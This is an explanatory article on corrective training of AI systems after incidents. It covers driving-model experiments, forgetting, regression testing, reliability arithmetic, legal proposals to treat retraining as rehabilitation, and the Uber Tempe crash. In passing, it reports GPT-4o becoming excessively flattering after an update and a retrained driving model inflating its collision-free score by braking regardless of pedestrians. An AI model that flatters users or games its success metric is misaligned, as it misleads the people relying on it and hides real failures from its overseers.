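# Retraining AI systems on accident scenarios: data, simulation and effects on reliability

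## What retraining after an accident involves and how its effect is measured

In corrective training, developers further train an existing AI model on data chosen to cover situations where it failed. They do this after an incident, in which the system caused harm or broke a safety rule, and sometimes after a near miss, a dangerous encounter that ended without harm. Much of the published work concerns automated driving, where vehicles keep detailed sensor logs and a simulator can replay a crash without endangering anyone. Developers of language models do something similar with transcripts in which a model misbehaved. Some legal writers describe corrective training as a form of rehabilitation.

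Suppose a self-driving car passes a parked van, a pedestrian steps out from behind it, and the car brakes too late. Engineers use the sensor log to rebuild the street in a simulator, then rerun the moment with the pedestrian walking faster or the van standing a metre further on. They work out what a careful driver would have done in each version and train the car's policy (the learned rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes) on those answers. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, carried out nearly this whole sequence with publicly available driving models. They staged the event by placing a vehicle and a pedestrian into copies of real streets. After five rounds of training, the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, rose from 39.0% to 76.5% on test scenes.

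That number measures success on similar scenarios. It does not measure whether the system would now avoid a particular past accident, or how often it fails across everything it does. A network may memorize one crash and still hit the next pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. It may also pass every parked van safely because it now drives very slowly, even on empty streets.

### From the record to the scenario

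Retraining after an accident starts with preserving the record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when the system is an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser. They need the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact version of the model, settings such as the random seed, and a log of what changed between versions. They need the exact version because a developer who has kept only the updated system can no longer replay the failure as it happened.

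Retraining too early can therefore destroy evidence. Under the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident and correct the fault. But it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider must report the incident within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. The Act's high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

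The next step is to find the cause, which determines whether retraining is the right response. In 2023 a driverless car operated by the American company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to The Robot Report, the car's software predicted the bus's motion from its front section, which was no longer in the car's view, and so braked late for the rear section directly ahead. Cruise's own account, *Why we do AV recalls*, attributed the collision to a rare combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed.

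Other causes lie outside the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on database queries stops it from retrieving a customer's order history. More training would not give the agent access to that data. Sometimes the developer cannot determine the exact cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

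Once engineers have identified a cause, they describe the event as a scenario, which specifies the place, parties, conditions and timing so that a simulator can replay or vary them. A simulated copy of a recorded event is called a reconstruction. Luo and colleagues reconstructed 140 street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and inserted a pedestrian and a vehicle that hid the pedestrian. They set the difficulty by choosing how much time, between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds, would be left before a collision when the pedestrian first came into view. From that value they calculated when the pedestrian had to start moving.

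Varying the scenario keeps the model from learning only a single street and shows where it still fails. After each round, Luo and colleagues measured the failure rate at every level of difficulty, then generated more scenarios at the levels where it was highest. With the same amount of training, this method reached a collision-free rate of 75.1%, compared with 69.1% when they spread the new scenarios evenly across the levels.

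Each of their scenarios also had a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When the researchers left the twins out of the training data, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but the model's score for forward progress on the road without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224. The model was braking whether or not a pedestrian was there, so the collision-free rate alone would have made it look better than the model trained with the twins.

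Developers can use accidents involving other organizations' systems. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press and research reports on AI failures. It is modeled on commercial aviation's shared accident record, which accounts for much of that industry's safety. In one entry, a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her photograph on the side of a bus. McGregor urges engineers who build self-driving cars to include such images in their safety tests. The database can suggest scenarios, but it rarely has enough detail to reconstruct an accident. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports, which leave out activity logs and system details.

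Inside a company, the material for retraining comes from an incident-response plan. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts one from cybersecurity for developers of the most capable AI models. In the preparation stage, the developer decides which events will trigger a response and who may order it. Monitoring gathers the data that can reveal an incident, execution contains the harm and repairs the fault, and recovery returns the system to service after a root-cause review. O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to test the repair for new faults before the system returns to service, ideally with outside auditors.

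### Training, testing and release

Models are rarely retrained on corrective data alone. In the pedestrian experiments of Luo and colleagues, four of every five training examples came from the original driving data and one from the new scenarios. The model learned from demonstrations by a simple rule-based driver, which slowed before the parked vehicle, stopped for the pedestrian and drove on once the way was clear.

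Developers keep held-out scenarios out of training and use them only to test whether the correction generalises. Luo and colleagues used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions of the model, and 20 for the final score alone. They divided the scenes by source recording, so that no drive appeared in more than one group. The final score needs its own scenes because the version that does best on the selection scenes does so partly by luck, and its score on them would overstate its performance.

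Detailed scores also show how a model succeeds. ReCogDrive learned mainly to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. Its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. This retraining would do little to protect a pedestrian who stepped out where nothing had already prompted the car to slow down.

A regression test checks whether the changed system still does correctly what it did correctly before. Luo and colleagues rejected any version whose error on the original driving data had grown by more than 10%, and they kept the previous version whenever a new one did not improve on it. When they dropped the second rule, a fourth round of training lowered the collision-free rate from 75.1% to 70.1%.

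A good average can hide individual losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied cases that an old language model got right and its successor gets wrong, which researchers call negative flips. They measure them with a conditional probability:

negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right)

In one example, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair of models, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the same point with two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks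 three in ten but repairs two more than the first.

*MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, reports that negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) are more frequent when the average gain is small. Correcting one rare scenario will usually bring only a small average gain. Regression tests after an accident therefore have to compare the old and new versions case by case, and separately check the cases where a new failure would hurt someone.

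Gains measured in a simulator can shrink or vanish in the real world because of differences between the two, which engineers call the simulation gap. Luo and colleagues tested for this with a full-size van in an empty car park, where a rope pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original ReCogDrive model got past safely in 1 of 5 runs, and a version that had learned from demonstrations did so in 4 of 5. A third version had also practised by steering the simulated car itself. In the simulator it got past safely twice as often as the version trained only on demonstrations (85.9% against 42.9%), but on the real van it did so in only 2 of 5 runs. Five runs are too few to rank the versions with confidence, but the results show that a ranking from simulation needs checking on the road.

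After release, developers watch for recurrence, meaning another incident of the same kind. This is urgent for a fleet because many vehicles run the same software. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi struck a pickup truck that was being towed in Phoenix, and a second Waymo vehicle then struck the same truck, according to Tech Brew's *AV sector hits latest speed bump with Waymo incident in Phoenix* (2024).

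Measuring the effect of retraining also means checking for new kinds of failure. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) explains that updating a driving policy changes how the vehicle behaves, which leads it into different situations that may expose new weaknesses. The transport researcher Henry Liu uses the term "seesaw problem" for a related pattern, in which training away one problem is followed by another.

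### Corrections that leave the model unchanged

After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo updated its software and filed a recall notice. Cruise released an update two days after the bus collision and later recalled the earlier versions. In a vehicle recall, the remedy is the change the manufacturer makes to correct the defect, and "software update" is an imprecise term for such a change. It is unclear from the public accounts of both cases whether engineers retrained a network, edited ordinary code or did both. The difference matters because the alternatives to retraining have different strengths and side effects.

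A programmer can change a hand-written rule, for instance by capping the car's speed beside parked vans. Anyone who reads the code can see what the rule does, and the learned parts of the system stay as they were. But the rule covers only what the programmer foresaw, and it works only if the system recognises a parked van.

A developer can also roll the system back to an older version. This works well when an update introduced the fault, but it also brings back any faults the update had fixed. Sheng and Lu tested a partial rollback, in which a program estimates which inputs the new model is likely to get wrong and sends only those to the old one. They present it as a proof of concept because no single warning signal worked across all tasks and models.

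Restricting where or how the system operates is often the quickest measure. A taxi company can keep its cars out of fog or away from a construction zone. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues list blocking certain users, capping the number of requests, banning high-stakes uses and withdrawing the model. A restriction makes the dangerous scenario rarer, but the system remains just as likely to fail when the scenario arises.

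Finally, engineers can add a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the system's perception or decisions and steps in when they look unsafe. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey such monitors for cameras and other sensors. A monitor is useful even after retraining because, as they point out, training data covers only a small part of what can happen in the world and tends to under-represent rare conditions.

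### Why training on one failure changes other behaviour

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that it uses for many different inputs. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the error on the training examples. If those examples show only pedestrians behind parked vans, the adjustments that improve the network's handling of them can worsen its handling of roundabouts, because nothing in the procedure preserves that ability.

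Training a network further on new data can damage its earlier abilities, and researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent large language model, traces the literature to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and warns that in language models the losses can extend to reasoning and safety behaviour. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced the effect by teaching a tiny language model to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add with a remainder. With ordinary training, each new skill wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

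Data from failures is especially risky in this respect because it is narrow. *RECALL* (2026) trained robot-control models only on new demonstrations of how to recover from difficult situations. The best version from one such run succeeded in 56.4% of the tasks that the new data did not concern, but in only 0.4% of the tasks it was meant to improve. Mixing old data with the new preserved the robots' earlier abilities and improved their performance on the targeted tasks.

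A related danger is overfitting, in which a network learns details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. A network retrained on a single crash might learn to brake for the colour of the van or the shape of the kerb. Training for too long has a similar effect. The driving model in *MindDrive* (2025), which learns by trial and error in a simulator, performed best after two passes of training. Further passes cut its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%. Its developers attribute the decline to overfitting on recent experience and forgetting what the model had learned earlier about road scenes.

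The usual defence is replay: developers mix examples from the original training into the new data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted one. In mathematical terms, training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures error, and replay adds a second term to it:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

The number λ sets how much the old data counts. A change to the weights that improves handling of parked vans but worsens handling of roundabouts now raises the second term, which discourages that change during training.

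Luo and colleagues measured the effect of replay. Without any old data, four rounds of training brought ReCogDrive's collision-free rate on the target scenario to 79.6%, but its error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%. With half the examples drawn from the old data, the collision-free rate was 76.7% and the error rose by 4.3%. Replay thus lowered the collision-free rate by about three percentage points and avoided about nine-tenths of the increase in error on ordinary driving.

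Forgetting can be reduced without the original data. Marek and colleagues had language models generate text resembling their own training data and penalised any change in the models' predictions on it, which nearly eliminated forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replaying approximate substitutes for the original data cut forgetting about threefold, and the models learned the new task just as well. Replaying old data may also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replay made training on new material up to about twice as data-efficient.

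Replay protects only the abilities that the replayed data exercises. It also requires the network to have spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on so much text that it had little capacity left, and it could then get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Successive corrections can also interfere with each other. Luo and colleagues taught the driving model AutoVLA to stop at stop signs. The original model reached a success rate of 89.7% after four rounds. The version they had already corrected for hidden pedestrians reached only 59.9%, although it kept nearly all of its skill with pedestrians.

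### The failure rate over everything the system does

To judge a correction as a whole, one has to weigh the repaired scenario against all the others. The overall failure rate is a sum over scenarios:

overall failure rate = Σ (frequency of the scenario × failure rate in that scenario)

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability in this way, using how often each input occurs and whether the model gets it wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) writes the same quantity as an integral for continuous inputs and relates it to an older engineering measure, the probability of failure on demand. The input frequencies make up the operational profile, a concept that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits to the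 software engineer John Musa. If the profile changes, for instance when a taxi service moves to another city, the failure rate changes even though the software has not.

In an invented example, a scenario occurs in 1 of every 10,000 trips, and the system fails in it 20% of the time. On all other trips, it fails once in every 100,000. Corrective training cuts the failure rate in the scenario to 2%, but the failure rate on other trips either rises by 30% or triples.

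| Failures per 100,000 trips | Before | After, others up 30% | After, others tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scenario | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On all other trips | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

With the smaller side effect, the correction halves total failures. With the larger one, the system becomes slightly more dangerous than before, although it handles the scenario that prompted the work ten times better. The correction breaks even if it multiplies other failures by 2.8. Even a perfect repair without side effects would leave 1 failure per 100,000 trips, so further work on this scenario alone soon brings little benefit.

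Showing such a change from experience takes a great many trips. If a system fails with probability p on each trip, it completes n trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives n of about 3/p. By this result, known as the rule of three, about 3/p trips without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For the improved system in the example, with p at 1.5 in 100,000, that is about 200,000 trips. A system whose true rate is exactly 1.5 in 100,000 would complete that many without a failure only one time in twenty, so in practice a developer needs either a system whose true rate is well below p or a longer trial in which some failures occur.

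Checking the repaired scenario on the road is harder still. Confirming that the system now fails in it less than 2% of the time takes about 150 encounters without a failure, which means 1.5 million trips if the scenario occurs once per 10,000 trips. A statistical test would need on the order of ten million trips with each version to detect a rise in other failures from 1 to 1.3 per 100,000 trips. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 1 million miles without a human driver when one of them hit the bus. To show with 95% confidence that such collisions now happened less than once per million miles, the company would have needed about 3 million more miles without a repeat.

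The rule also assumes that trips are independent and that future use resembles the trial. The trips of the two Waymo cars that hit the same truck were not independent.

Developers rely on simulation, where they can run 150 encounters with a hidden pedestrian in an afternoon. A simulator can estimate how often the system fails in a given scenario, though differences between the simulation and real conditions limit the estimate's accuracy. Developers need records of real use to estimate how often the scenario occurs, and their overall failure rate leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought to simulate.

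## The legal proposal to treat retraining as rehabilitation

Courts usually justify a criminal sentence by four purposes. Retribution gives offenders the penalty they deserve. Deterrence uses the threat of punishment to discourage the offender and others from committing crimes. Rehabilitation changes offenders, for instance through treatment or schooling, so that they stop offending. Incapacitation removes the opportunity to offend, most often by locking the person up. Rehabilitation and incapacitation can work even on someone who feels no guilt, which makes them the easiest to apply to a machine.

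The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has long argued that a court could convict an AI system of a crime. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposed three models of liability. Under perpetration via another, the offender is the person who uses the system as a tool. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers or users are liable for an unplanned crime that followed naturally from what they set the system to do. Under direct liability, the system itself is the offender.

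Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Giannini explains in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* how Hallevy's 2015 book attributes a guilty mind to machines. Hallevy divides awareness into taking in facts through the senses and combining them into a general picture. A robot guard does both when it detects a movement, asks the intruder to identify themselves and checks the answer against its memory. For intent, Hallevy relies on a presumption about human offenders, that people who foresee a result as very likely and act anyway intend that result. Hallevy argues that a system meets the same test when it calculates the likely result of an action and acts on the calculation.

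In Giannini's summary, Hallevy argues that retribution and deterrence would be useless as punishments for a robot, though they could still work on the people involved in the offence. Rehabilitation could refine the machine-learning process so that the system makes better decisions, much as it should give a human defendant better tools for facing reality. Incapacitation is the last resort, for systems that have proved unable to change through learning.

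This argument applies only to systems that can learn, and it mostly leaves out who trains them. A driving model such as ReCogDrive, whose handling of hidden pedestrians Luo and colleagues corrected, does not change by itself after a crash, and engineers decide what it learns.

Hallevy has been more specific about other punishments. In a Washington Post interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, Hallevy defined imprisonment for a robot as a ban on its useful daily tasks, but doubted that this would work as well as imprisonment does on people and suggested community service, such as cleaning streets. Shutting the robot down would be the death penalty. A ban on freeway driving, as in one of the Waymo cases discussed later, is partial incapacitation.

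The preface to the 2015 book is more cautious. Hallevy allows that perhaps the law should not yet impose criminal liability on technological systems, but he considers such liability an inevitable "odd consequence" unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law. One can therefore read the proposal partly as a complaint that these definitions are loose enough to include machines.

### The comparison with corporations

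Criminal law in many countries already punishes corporations, which have no bodies or feelings. *Officer, arrest that robot!* (Kaplan, 2015) builds on this fact with a story about a home robot that goes out to buy coffee. The robot has recently seen a crowd applaud a bystander for subduing a purse snatcher. On its way, it sees a man grapple with a woman and take her purse. They are a married couple arguing over the car keys, but the robot wrestles the man to the ground and calls the police.

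The owner blames the manufacturer, which replies that nothing like this has happened in millions of hours of use. The judge holds the robot responsible and orders it to serve the injured man for twelve months, with its memory of the purse-snatching erased.

Kaplan, a technologist, asks how such a sentence could do justice to the robot, and answers by analogy with corporations. A court cannot send a company to prison, but it can fine it, void its contracts, exclude it from markets, put it under outside oversight or close it down. Fines work because most companies exist to make money. More generally, Kaplan argues, punishment interferes with the offender's ability to achieve its goals. A machine that pursues goals rationally will change its behaviour when it meets an obstacle, perhaps after seeing other instances of itself held to account. Kaplan counts this as both deterrence and rehabilitation.

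The comparison between a driving model and a corporation leaves out the people inside the company. A fine changes a corporation because managers read the judgment and rewrite the procedures. Fining a driving model does not change its weights. A penalty can change the model only if an engineer builds it into training, for example as a lower score for driving too close to a pedestrian, and then the change comes from the engineer's choice of scores.

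The judge's remedy in the story also differs from corrective training. Erasing the memory resembles rolling software back to an earlier version. It removes a misleading example but does not teach the robot to tell a robbery from a quarrel, so the robot could make the same mistake after watching another rescue.

### What punishing an AI would achieve and cost

Abbott and Sarch (2019), two legal scholars at the University of Surrey, consider the idea most fully in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized it along with its purchases.

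In that case the police could pursue the people who had supplied the money and hosted the exhibition. Abbott and Sarch therefore imagine a harder case. A shopping program buys necessities for college dormitories and learns from users that "necessities" has a broader meaning than its developers had in mind. It then buys Ecstasy, which the developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine in effect commits the crime and nobody can identify a person who acted with criminal culpability. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a similar gap in warfare, where some writers object to autonomous weapons because nobody could fittingly be punished for the harm the weapons did.

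Abbott and Sarch judge punishment by its benefits, the limits fairness sets and the alternatives. They find two benefits. The threat of punishment could deter harmful conduct in general, and a conviction could express society's condemnation of the harm. The legal scholar Ying Hu, whose work Giannini also covers, explains that deterrence could work even if the robot fears nothing, because manufacturers and users would build in safeguards to avoid sanctions on it.

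It is unfair to punish anyone who lacks the capacity for guilt. Abbott and Sarch offer three ways to address this objection to punishing an AI. Courts could attribute people's mental states to the AI, as American courts do when they hold a company liable for an employee's crime. Legislators could use strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. Or courts could develop a test for the AI's own mental states. Abbott and Sarch argue that institutions define legal culpability for their own purposes, so it can differ from moral blame. They do not contend that an AI is morally responsible.

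Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject punishment, because its drawbacks could be large and less disruptive measures could achieve much the same. One drawback is conceptual confusion, as when a court speaks of guilt in something that may have no mind. A conviction might also wrongly suggest, for instance, that a machine has the same standing as a person. They also warn of "spillover", in which the penalty harms innocent people, such as an owner who loses a useful machine, and "rights creep", in which an entity that can stand trial gradually acquires legal rights as well. They would instead make modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people and perhaps expand civil liability, under which those responsible pay compensation. They think civil liability fits the present scale of the problem and departs less from existing practice.

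Abbott and Sarch list reprogramming as a possible punishment for an AI, alongside censure and deactivation. But ordinary corrective training would hardly qualify as punishment under the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition, which Hu adopts. Hart requires a legal authority to impose an unpleasant consequence on an offender for breaking a legal rule. A developer who retrains a model after a crash is acting on its own initiative to prevent another crash. A court could order the same retraining as a sentence, but a safety regulator could also order it without the AI being convicted.

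### Whether a machine can take blame

*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) argues that a robot is not a suitable recipient of punishment at all, because it cannot conceive of itself as morally responsible or understand retribution. The argument draws mainly on German law, which so far does not allow even corporations to be convicted. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1952 that adults may be blamed because they can choose right over wrong and adapt their conduct to the law. Gless and colleagues see no such capacity in a machine that completes tasks according to its programming.

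Gless and colleagues also consider a less demanding theory, in which blame serves to restore the community's trust in a law that someone has broken. On this view, a crime threatens the law because the offender takes part in society's discussion of right and wrong and so calls the rule into question by breaking it. Young children and people with certain severe mental illnesses cannot challenge a rule in this way. The law may restrain them if they are dangerous, but it makes little sense to treat them as culpable. Gless and colleagues place robots in the same position.

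Sanctions raise a similar problem. A robot cannot know that it has property, so its owner or a compensation fund pays any fine. Destroying the robot may look like an execution to people, but it means nothing to a machine without a will to live.

The German author Lasse Quarck, another writer in Giannini's survey, replies that nobody can prove humans have free will either. According to Quarck, society assigns guilt to settle the conflict that a wrong has caused, and it could do the same when an algorithm commits the wrong. This answers the objection about free will better than the one about understanding. A society can assign guilt to anything, as medieval courts did with animals, but doing so does not enable the accused to understand that guilt.

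Gless and colleagues expect that the position could change. They suggest that a machine able to recognise its own actions as undesirable could in some adapted sense take blame, and that the last step would be for it to connect a sanction with its earlier wrong. Current language models can explain why an action was harmful, including one of their own that appears in a transcript. It is disputed whether this amounts to the self-reflection that Gless and colleagues have in mind, but a driving model that outputs only steering and braking clearly lacks it.

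In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people across two studies about legal personhood for AI and existing forms of liability. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not attribute mental states to them. Yet they did not believe that punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence, and they were unwilling to give the machines the assets or physical independence that fines or confinement would require.

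These answers give some support to the idea that a conviction could serve an expressive purpose. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan goes further and argues that punishing a robot is worthwhile for the psychological satisfaction it gives victims. But a wish to punish is poor evidence that punishment works, and the participants themselves doubted it would. Rehabilitation depends on whether the system behaves differently afterwards, not on whether people want it punished.

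### Rehabilitation compared with repair

Corrective training resembles the rehabilitation of a person in some respects and the repair of a product in others.

| | Rehabilitating a person | Repairing a product | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Habits, skills or outlook | A faulty part | Weights that serve many tasks |
| Role of the one corrected | Usually takes part and may resist | None | None in the choice of training |
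| Reach | One person | Each item repaired | Every copy that gets the new weights |
| Side effects | Hard to predict | Usually local | Can spread to unrelated behaviour |
| Who answers for a repeat | The offender | Maker, repairer or owner | Developer or operator |

A person in a rehabilitation programme may come to see why the act was wrong, or may fake progress to get out sooner. Nothing like this happens when engineers retrain a driving model. A complete description of ReCogDrive's new tendency to slow down before parked vehicles need not mention remorse or a new respect for pedestrians.

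Hallevy could answer that the state also judges rehabilitation by conduct. A prison programme that halves reoffending is a success whatever its participants privately think. Some measures also act on people who do not cooperate. Hu equates rewriting a robot's moral algorithms with a hospital order, by which a court sends an offender for psychiatric treatment. A hospital order is closer to retraining than a prison programme is, because it can apply to someone the law does not blame.

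Repair is also an imperfect comparison, because a mechanic knows what a new brake pad will do, while engineers have to test a retrained network to find out how it behaves. Repair is still a more accurate description than rehabilitation of who does the work, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the result is certain.

Rehabilitation also assumes that the person who leaves prison is the same person who entered it. The philosopher John Locke, whom Gless and colleagues quote, held that people are accountable for past acts because they are conscious of them as their own. A retrained driving model has no memory of the crash. Retraining changes its weights, often using simulated scenes that never took place.

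The offender is even harder to identify when a system has many copies. Kaplan compares instances of a learning machine to identical twins, who become different people through different experiences. The comparison fits a home robot that learns while running errands, but not a fleet of cars that all receive the same weights from the developer. If one of those cars hits a cyclist, convicting that car alone leaves the same fault in all the others, while convicting the software version punishes cars that have harmed nobody.

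Legislators could borrow a solution from corporate law, which identifies a company by its registration, so the company remains the same legal person even if it replaces every employee and director. They could register an AI system and treat each update as a change within it. They would also have to stop developers from escaping a bad record by releasing the next version under a new name. For safety, though, identity matters less than a good log of versions, because passengers need to know how the software now on the road behaves in the situation that led to the crash, whether or not it counts as the same offender.

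The word "rehabilitation" may also draw attention away from the people who built the system. In Kaplan's story, the manufacturer pays nothing. The judge uses the American slave codes as a precedent, which held enslaved people culpable for crimes and spared their owners. This is a troubling model for modern law because it let those with power over the accused avoid responsibility.

Gless and colleagues argue that a robot's unpredictability does not excuse its operator, a term they use for producers, programmers and owners, just as a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot plead that tigers are wild animals. Under German law, a producer must test a product before selling it, monitor complaints once it is in use, and if necessary warn customers, recall the product or stop selling it. A producer who neglects these duties may be guilty of causing injury or death by omission. These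 duties suit corrective training well because they fall on the party that can retrain the robot. Because robots benefit society, Gless and colleagues would hold operators criminally liable only for failing to take reasonable measures, so there would still be some accidents for which nobody could be convicted.

Defenders of robot liability reply that it need not excuse anyone else. Hallevy's models can be combined, so a court could convict both the system and its programmer. Hu adds that charging the robot could help investigators find the people at fault, since employees who had done nothing wrong would have a reason to cooperate. This could work if prosecutors pursued the people as energetically as the machine. The danger arises when they do not and a company can present its product as a reformed offender.

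Someone must also decide whether to return the system to use. A court or parole board decides whether a prisoner is ready for release, but after an AI incident the developer may train the new version, design the tests and judge the results, all while losing money every day the system is out of service. O'Brien and colleagues propose involving outside auditors, which would reduce this conflict of interest. A regulator could also keep its own held-out scenarios so that the developer could not train on them.

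A retrained car could be released conditionally, like a prisoner on parole. It could return first to a few streets, or with a safety driver, and have these restrictions lifted as it builds up a safe driving record. Before release, testers can also put the same model through the same emergency thousands of times, which parole boards cannot do with a prisoner. Differences between simulation and real roads limit how much testers learn from this, so the first months on the road are still part of the test.

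### The claim that later cases can test

The legal argument may never be settled, but rehabilitation also involves a factual claim: corrective training lowers the chance that the system will repeat the harm. In symbols,

P(harm | scenario, retrained model) < P(harm | scenario, original model)

Researchers can test this on the original scenario and on held-out ones. Hallevy hopes that a system will learn to make better decisions, which is a broader goal because it requires a lower failure rate across everything the system does.

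A clean record under a restriction such as a freeway ban is weaker evidence that retraining has worked, just as a prisoner who commits no burglaries while in a cell has not necessarily reformed.

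## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, replayed with corrected software

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber later changed the software and ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, and the result is public.

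The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was following a mapped test route at night, at about the speed limit of 45 mph. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg, the pedestrian, was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

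### What the system detected

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her from then on, mainly with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
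| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

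### Why the car did not brake

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so each change made Herzberg look like a new object. A program needs at least two positions to work out that something is moving across the road. Without them, the software relied on assumptions based on the classification. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

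Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross. It could predict a crossing only from the person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

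Uber had also designed the software to delay braking after it recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity) or for a jerk, meaning a rate of change in braking, above 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

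After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow gradually, without using full braking to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the pause took up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the pause, the car would not have reached full braking in time, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s².

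Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs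 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

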